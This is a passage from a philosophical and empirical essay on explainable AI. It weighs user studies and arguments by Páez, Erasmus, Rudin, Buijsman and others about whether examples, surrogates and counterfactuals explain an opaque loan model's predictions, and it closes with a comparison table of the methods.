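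In the main study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Step-by-step adjustments led to smaller errors and narrower ranges than examples alone, linear adjustments or a line fitted through the examples. Two examples were better than one, but errors were higher with four than with three. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly by the researchers' strict standard. Ford and Keane's better-chosen digits likewise improved people's judgments without seeming more helpful to them.

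Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately people estimated true values, but they present the result as better understanding of the AI's decisions. The last step of each adjustment describes a house with the same features as the one in question, so its value is close to the model's prediction. Earlier in the project, the researchers noticed that participants based their ranges on the spread of these adjusted values. People could therefore do well by copying the adjusted values. It would be more informative to remove the adjustments and ask people what the model would predict if the house were larger.

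### What short experiments leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were new to the program. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Baer and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 12 minutes, and Celar and Byrne's experiments took about 15. A loan officer who works with a model for a year has far more chances to notice patterns in its predictions, but also to stop reading its explanations. Neither study can show which would happen.

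Experts may also want different things from an explanation. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five real estate professionals, who liked explanations that compared houses because this matched how they worked. One objected that the imaginary houses between the example and the real one had no market prices, so relying on them could add uncertainty to the estimate. Someone who had never valued a house would be less likely to raise this objection.

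Simple data let researchers know the right answer but limit how far the results apply. Baer and colleagues' rule concerned a single bump, and more than half of the people with perfect highlighting still got fewer than 16 of 20 curves right. Real models are usually more complicated, and their explanations are often less accurate. All of Baer and colleagues' participants also saw some highlighting, so the study can't show whether bad highlighting is worse than none. Celar and Byrne chose cases close to the legal limit, where prediction is hardest, and their participants risked nothing by deciding to drive.

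Some researchers now use models in place of participants, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in model with explanations and another without them, then measures the difference in how accurately the two predict the original model's outputs. This difference can show that an explanation contains useful information, but people may not notice or remember that information.

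*Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests whether language models standing in for participants reproduce a fixed human ranking, with counterfactuals first, causal statements second and a control condition last. But in Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people rated counterfactuals above causal statements and yet predicted the app's decisions equally well with both. A simulated participant that always favored counterfactuals would therefore match people's ratings but not their prediction accuracy.

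## Whether these methods explain a prediction

A user who can predict a model's decisions may well understand them. That doesn't settle whether the examples, analogies or changed inputs that helped the user also explain those decisions. Páez thinks they don't. His argument extends over two papers and runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation must be true.
2. People can't get a true explanatory account of an opaque model's prediction.
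3. So examples, analogies and changed inputs don't explain predictions.
4. Understanding doesn't have to rest entirely on truths.
5. So researchers should judge these methods by the understanding they give.

The requirement that an explanation be true is the least controversial step. Páez notes that the field could drop this requirement, as some theories of explanation do, or stipulate its own meaning for "explanation", though he considers the second option arbitrary.

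But a true explanation doesn't have to be complete. An investigator who blames faulty wiring for a house fire explains the fire without tracing the path of the flames. A bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that an income of 30 was too low for a debt of 12, without revealing its formula. The methods therefore fail to explain a prediction only if people can't get even a partial true account of it. Páez's arguments mostly concern complete accounts.

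### Deducing a prediction from all the weights

In 2021 Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued that complexity can't make anything unexplainable. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to contain a law and facts that together imply the event being explained. Replacing the law with a thousand smaller laws that jointly imply it makes the explanation harder to understand, but the explanation still implies the event. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that it is still an explanation, leaving aside whether it is a good one.

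They apply this to a network that classifies images. They explain a classification by listing premises that together imply it: every weight, the connections between the units, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network returns the most probable class.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to show such a deduction in full. This one gives the same score as the loan model for anyone with a debt of 10 or more:

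- Unit A = income − 2 × debt, or 0 if that is negative.
- Unit B = 2 × debt − income, or 0 if that is negative.
- Score = A − B.

The refused applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 12, so A is 6, B is 0 and the score is 6. The bank approves only applicants who score at least 20, so it refuses the loan. For a modern network, the deduction would have the same form but involve millions or billions of weights.

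Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the prediction, known or unknown. It is false if it means a true text that somebody can always provide. He gives three reasons why a list of weights can't be such a text:

- Nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the features of the input.
- Nobody can verify the weights, because people have no direct access to the hidden layers.
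- A list of weights is not a law.

### Reading the weights and understanding them

The claim about verification is wrong for anyone who has the trained network. A developer can print every weight and record every unit's activation, including those in the hidden layers. Caruana and colleagues used these activations to find similar patients.

Páez appeals here to the problem of identifiability. A model is not identifiable if even a very large training set leaves more than one possible setting of its weights. The small network is not identifiable. Exchanging A and B, along with their weights, changes the list but not the scores. Halving the weights that lead into A and doubling the one that leads out of it has the same effect. For the applicant, A would then be 3, and 2 × 3 is still 6. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which version the bank uses, but the bank can check the file. An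 applicant can't check it only because the bank keeps it secret, and disclosure would solve that.

In 2019 Páez also argued that many opaque models involve chance, because developers use randomness in selecting data, training and evaluation. But randomness in training affects which network the developers end up with, not whether they can interpret it afterwards. An ordinary classifier always returns the same output for the same input, and Páez accepts in a later chapter that a trained model "does not behave stochastically".

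The difficulty is comprehension. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that researchers know neural networks completely at the lowest level, to any precision, and still struggle to understand them. This supports Páez's point about making sense of the weights, although a description may be true even if nobody can follow it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It calls the full record of a network's calculations on one input a "straightforward explanation". It considers this explanation valid, because the record describes the causes inside the model and is falsifiable, but not good, because the record treats each input separately and contains no general principles.

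Whether people can understand an account also depends on what tools they may use. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) makes this point about Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which depends on whether users can predict a method's results. If users may use tools, they can run a copy of the network, so every network is interpretable. If they may not, most of modern science isn't interpretable, because scientists can do little without instruments.

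A sensible compromise is to let people use tools to find a pattern, but require that they can then reason with it themselves. By this standard, nobody has a complete account of an opaque model's prediction, almost by the definition of "opaque", but someone could still have a partial one.

### Laws and causal processes in a network

Páez's remaining objection is that laws must be general. Hempel denied that a finite list of particular facts could be a law, and Páez thinks a description of a model's weights is such a list. He writes that there is "nothing general in a trained ML model".

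This is hard to reconcile with his remark earlier in the chapter that a model resembles a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. That remark seems right, since the three lines that define the small network determine the score for every income and debt, including combinations no applicant has ever had. A better objection to treating the network as a law is that those lines describe one particular bank's program, whereas Hempel thought laws shouldn't refer to particular things. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network amounts to a law.

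Erasmus and colleagues also offer a causal version, in which signals pass between a network's units much as they do between neurons. Páez answers that Salmon's theory requires physical processes, but the units exchange numbers, so talk of causes is only an analogy. The computer's circuits do interact physically, but nobody could match those events to the mathematics, and each run may use different parts of the hardware.

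These replies show that the weights fit Hempel's and Salmon's theories badly, but this matters less if a different theory fits well. Páez finds it odd that Erasmus and colleagues didn't choose an account like Woodward's, which requires neither laws nor physical contact.

### Whether a post hoc explanation has to be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. A useful explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere.

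This is a good argument about simple models that approximate an entire opaque one. For example, the rule that the bank approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 20 is wrong for some people with debts below 10. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start.

The argument doesn't apply to statements about part of a model, because an explanation can leave out most of what a model does and still be accurate about the part it describes. For example, the statement that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of 44 with the same debt is entirely true, even though it describes only part of the loan model.

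Even a false stand-in may be useful, because scientists also use models that are partly false. Oh and Jin adopt Fleisher's description of a post hoc explanation as a model of a model, which suggests a defense of methods such as LIME. The false assumptions behind the ideal gas law keep it simple and show what hardly matters under ordinary conditions. Other idealizations leave out things that do matter to make one pattern stand out. For example, to explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, which isolates the long-term benefit of returning favors.

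A local surrogate can work in the same ways. Around the refused applicant, it gives employment a weight of 0. That weight is wrong for the loan model as a whole, but it correctly indicates that slightly more or less time in the job makes no difference at a debt of 12.

A surrogate fitted over a wider region gave employment a weight of 1, which was wrong for every applicant. That surrogate was also simple, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a useful idealization from a mistake. Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails and have a more accurate equation for those conditions. A user who sees only a surrogate's weights usually knows neither where it fails nor what to use instead. The defense shows that a false surrogate can help people understand a model, but not that a given surrogate does.

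Páez also accepts surrogates that are only "true enough", and he prefers surrogates that cover the whole model to single counterfactuals. One of his examples is a set of short decision lists that predict strokes about as well as some opaque models. By his description, though, the lists were learned from the patient data, as the opaque models were. They show that doctors could sometimes do without an opaque model, as Rudin argues, but they don't explain the decisions of one already in use.

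### Explaining a decision by saying what would change it

If true statements about part of a model can explain its predictions, changed inputs are the obvious place to find them. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that a minimal explanation requires little under Woodward's account. It needs a general statement that is approximately true, implies the actual outcome, and correctly gives at least one different outcome.

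Suppose the bank tells the applicant: "At a debt of 12, we refuse incomes below 44 and approve the rest, and yours is 30." This statement is true, it implies the refusal, and it correctly implies that the bank would have approved an income of 50. It therefore explains the refusal in Woodward's sense, although it does not cover other debts.

A counterfactual by itself falls just short of explaining a prediction. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with an income of 44" still has to guess whether an income of 43 or 50 would have been enough. Buijsman points out that such methods present a single case, not a generalization that covers a range of cases. Counterfactuals with ranges do provide that generalization.

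Páez lists Watson and Floridi, and also Buijsman, among those who have applied this kind of account to AI. He objects that counterfactual methods show how to change an output but not why it changes. He also thinks that genuine counterfactuals require laws or a complete causal model, and that these methods wrongly assume that features don't affect one another.

The objection that features affect one another matters when a changed input is used as advice, but not when it is used only to state what the program would return. Anyone who can run the program can check such a statement.

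The complaint about "how" and "why" partly depends on which question someone is asking. Buijsman borrows an example from Lipton, whose three-year-old son threw his food on the floor and said he was full. This explained why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he hadn't left it on the plate. Likewise, the income threshold explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving the loan. It doesn't explain why the threshold is 44, which depends on how the model weighs debt.

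Knowing the deeper reason has practical value. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, recount that James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure scurvy. Eating lemons was then a true explanation of a sailor's recovery. But for more than a century the cure sometimes failed, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained both the cures and the failures. Similarly, a pattern found by changing a model's inputs is a true but shallow explanation. It can fail outside the tested range, as an income threshold of 44 does once the applicant's debt changes.

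Another worry is that nobody can check the explanations. As Buijsman reports, Durán and Jongsma argue that a method for explaining an opaque model must itself be justified, so the problem of transparency only moves to the method. Buijsman replies that some methods are plainly correct about part of a model's behavior. A counterfactual correctly identifies a change that alters the output, and a heat map correctly marks an area that matters. But if that area contains a shovel, the user still doesn't know whether the network responded to its shape, its color or something else. The danger is that users will add an unchecked interpretation, such as "it recognized the shovel".

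### Testing an explanation

Boge and Mosig hold that the outputs of explanation methods usually aren't explanations by themselves, but can help scientists find one when combined with knowledge of the subject. They propose that the resulting explanation must make predictions that could turn out wrong.

To say when a test favors one explanation over another, they use an existing measure of how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E:

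power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that H fully explains E, and −1 means that H would fully explain the absence of E.

Suppose a loan officer considers two explanations of the refusal equally likely: employment makes no difference at a debt of 12, or two years in a job is too short. The officer enters 40 years instead of 2. Allowing for a data entry error, the officer expects another refusal with 95% probability if employment is irrelevant and 5% if two years was too short. A refusal would raise the probability that employment is irrelevant from 0.5 to 0.95, while an approval would lower it to 0.05. The power of the first explanation to account for a refusal is therefore (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the power of the second is −0.9. The model does refuse, so the test strongly favors the view that employment is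 irrelevant.

Boge and Mosig describe three studies that meet their requirement to different degrees:

- One team trained a network to recognize images of tumors and mapped the regions that mattered to it. The network might have been detecting cancerous tissue or merely bright pixels. The team stained the tissue to locate the cancer independently, and the results agreed with the maps. This supports a claim about the network, but teaches nothing new about cancer.
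- Another network identified tumors with a particular defect in DNA repair. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which researchers already associated with that defect. They had used this knowledge to interpret the maps, so the match couldn't also serve as a test.
- A third team used Shapley values to study models that predict whether a drug compound acts on two targets in the body or only one. In several cases the models appeared to rely on a caffeine structure within the compound. The team then found earlier laboratory work on a separate group of caffeine-based compounds that did act on two targets.

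Boge and Mosig conclude from the caffeine study that a connection between caffeine and acting on two targets was the only reasonable explanation left. This goes too far, since the earlier work shows that some caffeine-based compounds act on two targets, not that caffeine is the reason. They themselves suggest the stronger test of comparing a large, varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a similar group that don't.

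Their requirement is most useful for claims about how the world works. As Oh and Jin argue, even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't establish such claims by itself. Further experiments of the kind Boge and Mosig want could supply the missing evidence.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Schuster and Boge think explanations of the model itself are also hard to check, because researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare them with. They therefore rely on consistency, which for a single method means giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

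They cite evidence that popular methods fail these conditions. Several kinds of heat map look very similar for a trained network and for one with random weights. In another study, researchers shifted every input by a constant amount, and the heat maps changed although the predictions stayed the same. Rudin gave an example of nearly identical heat maps for completely different predictions. Both maps can correctly mark the important region without explaining why the network gave one answer rather than the other.

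Requiring similar explanations for similar cases can also count against a correct explanation. Suppose two people each have an income of 20 and have been employed for 2 years, but one has a debt of 10 and the other a debt of 9. The first scores 0 and the second scores 20 − 18 + 6 = 8, so the bank refuses both. One more year in the job would add nothing to the first score but 3 points to the second. A method that reports this difference is right, although the two applicants are nearly identical. Schuster and Boge let researchers decide how much variation to tolerate, but researchers may not know where such jumps occur in an opaque model.

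Consistency between methods is also unnecessary where a claim can be checked directly. For example, running the model shows whether an income of 44 would have led to approval. The lack of a right answer is a problem mainly for claims about what a network has learned to detect, such as cancerous tissue.

### Judging the methods by understanding

Páez's conclusion that these methods don't explain predictions is therefore too broad, because some of them provide true, checkable statements that meet Woodward's conditions. His proposal to judge the methods by the understanding they give doesn't depend on that conclusion, since even a true explanation can fail to help a user understand. The proposal also doesn't depend on whether understanding can rest on falsehoods, because users who are given a true statement about a model don't have to rely on a false one.

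Judging a method only by its users' success can miss their false beliefs, though. Páez counts fixing a system, improving it, profiting from it and even gaming it as signs of understanding. Suppose the bank falsely tells the applicant that two years of employment is too short. The applicant stays in the job for two more years and meanwhile pays off 4 of the debt. The new score is 30 − 16 + 12 = 26, and the bank approves the loan. The applicant has succeeded but still has a false belief about the refusal. Paying off that much debt would have been enough without the wait.

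People can also use a true statement without understanding it. An applicant who can't interpret a threshold can show it to an adviser or a court. Researchers should therefore check whether the statements a method produces are true, as well as whether people understand them.

### The methods compared

Schuster and Boge doubt that each method matches exactly one philosophical theory, and Boge and Mosig think the same method can contribute to several kinds of explanation. The table below therefore covers only what each method tells the user without further research. In the table, a method counts as satisfying Woodward's account if it gives the user a true generalization that answers at least one what-if question about the prediction.

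Showing similar cases usually satisfies none of the theories, but the entry for precedents reflects a deduction that they can support. If longer employment never turns an approval into a refusal, the model's refusal of Omar implies that it also refuses the applicant. This conclusion follows from a general statement and particular facts, as Hempel required, although it is doubtful whether the general statement is a law.

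| Method | Claim | What would make it false | What-if questions it answers | Traditional account it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | This stored case is the closest to yours and had this outcome | A closer stored case, or an error in the recorded outcome | At most one: what the model returns for the neighbor's figures | None |
| Prototype chosen from the data | This case is typical of its class | Another case represents the class better | None about the model | None |
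| Prototype built into a network | Similarity to this patch added this much to the total | A different score or weight in the network | How the total would change with the similarity score, but not how changing the picture would affect that score | Woodward's, for the final sum only |
| Exemplar with a caption | The model responds to this feature within a stated range of cases | Changing the feature makes no difference within that range | What happens when the feature changes within that range | Woodward's, if the caption is true |
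| Influential example | Without this training case, the output would have changed by this much | Retraining without the case gives a different result | What would happen if the case had less weight or were absent | Woodward's, for changes to the training data |
| Analogical proportion | Two pairs of cases differ in the same way, and so do their outputs | The differences between the cases or the outputs don't match | None reliably, unless the change has the same effect in both pairs | None without a law that justifies the comparison |
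| Precedent | A past case with the same outcome was at least as strong for the other outcome | A relevant difference favors the new case, or a feature works in the opposite direction | What happens in cases that are weaker still | Hempel's, if the model decided the past case and the general assumption is a law |
| Everyday analogy | This evidence is as strong as some familiar evidence | The evidence is stronger or weaker than the comparison suggests | None | None |
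| Varying one feature | With everything else fixed, the output follows this curve | Running the model gives a different value | What happens at any value of that feature shown on the curve | Woodward's |
| Local surrogate | Near this case, a simple formula approximates the model | The formula fits nearby cases badly | What happens after small changes to one or more features | Woodward's, where the formula fits |
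| Shapley values | These shares add up to the difference from a reference output | An error in calculating the shares | None reliably | None |
| Single counterfactual | This change would have produced a different output | The model returns the same output after the change | One | None, though it falls only just short of Woodward's |
| Counterfactual with ranges | Any values within these ranges would have produced a different output | Some values within the ranges don't | What happens anywhere within the ranges | Woodward's |
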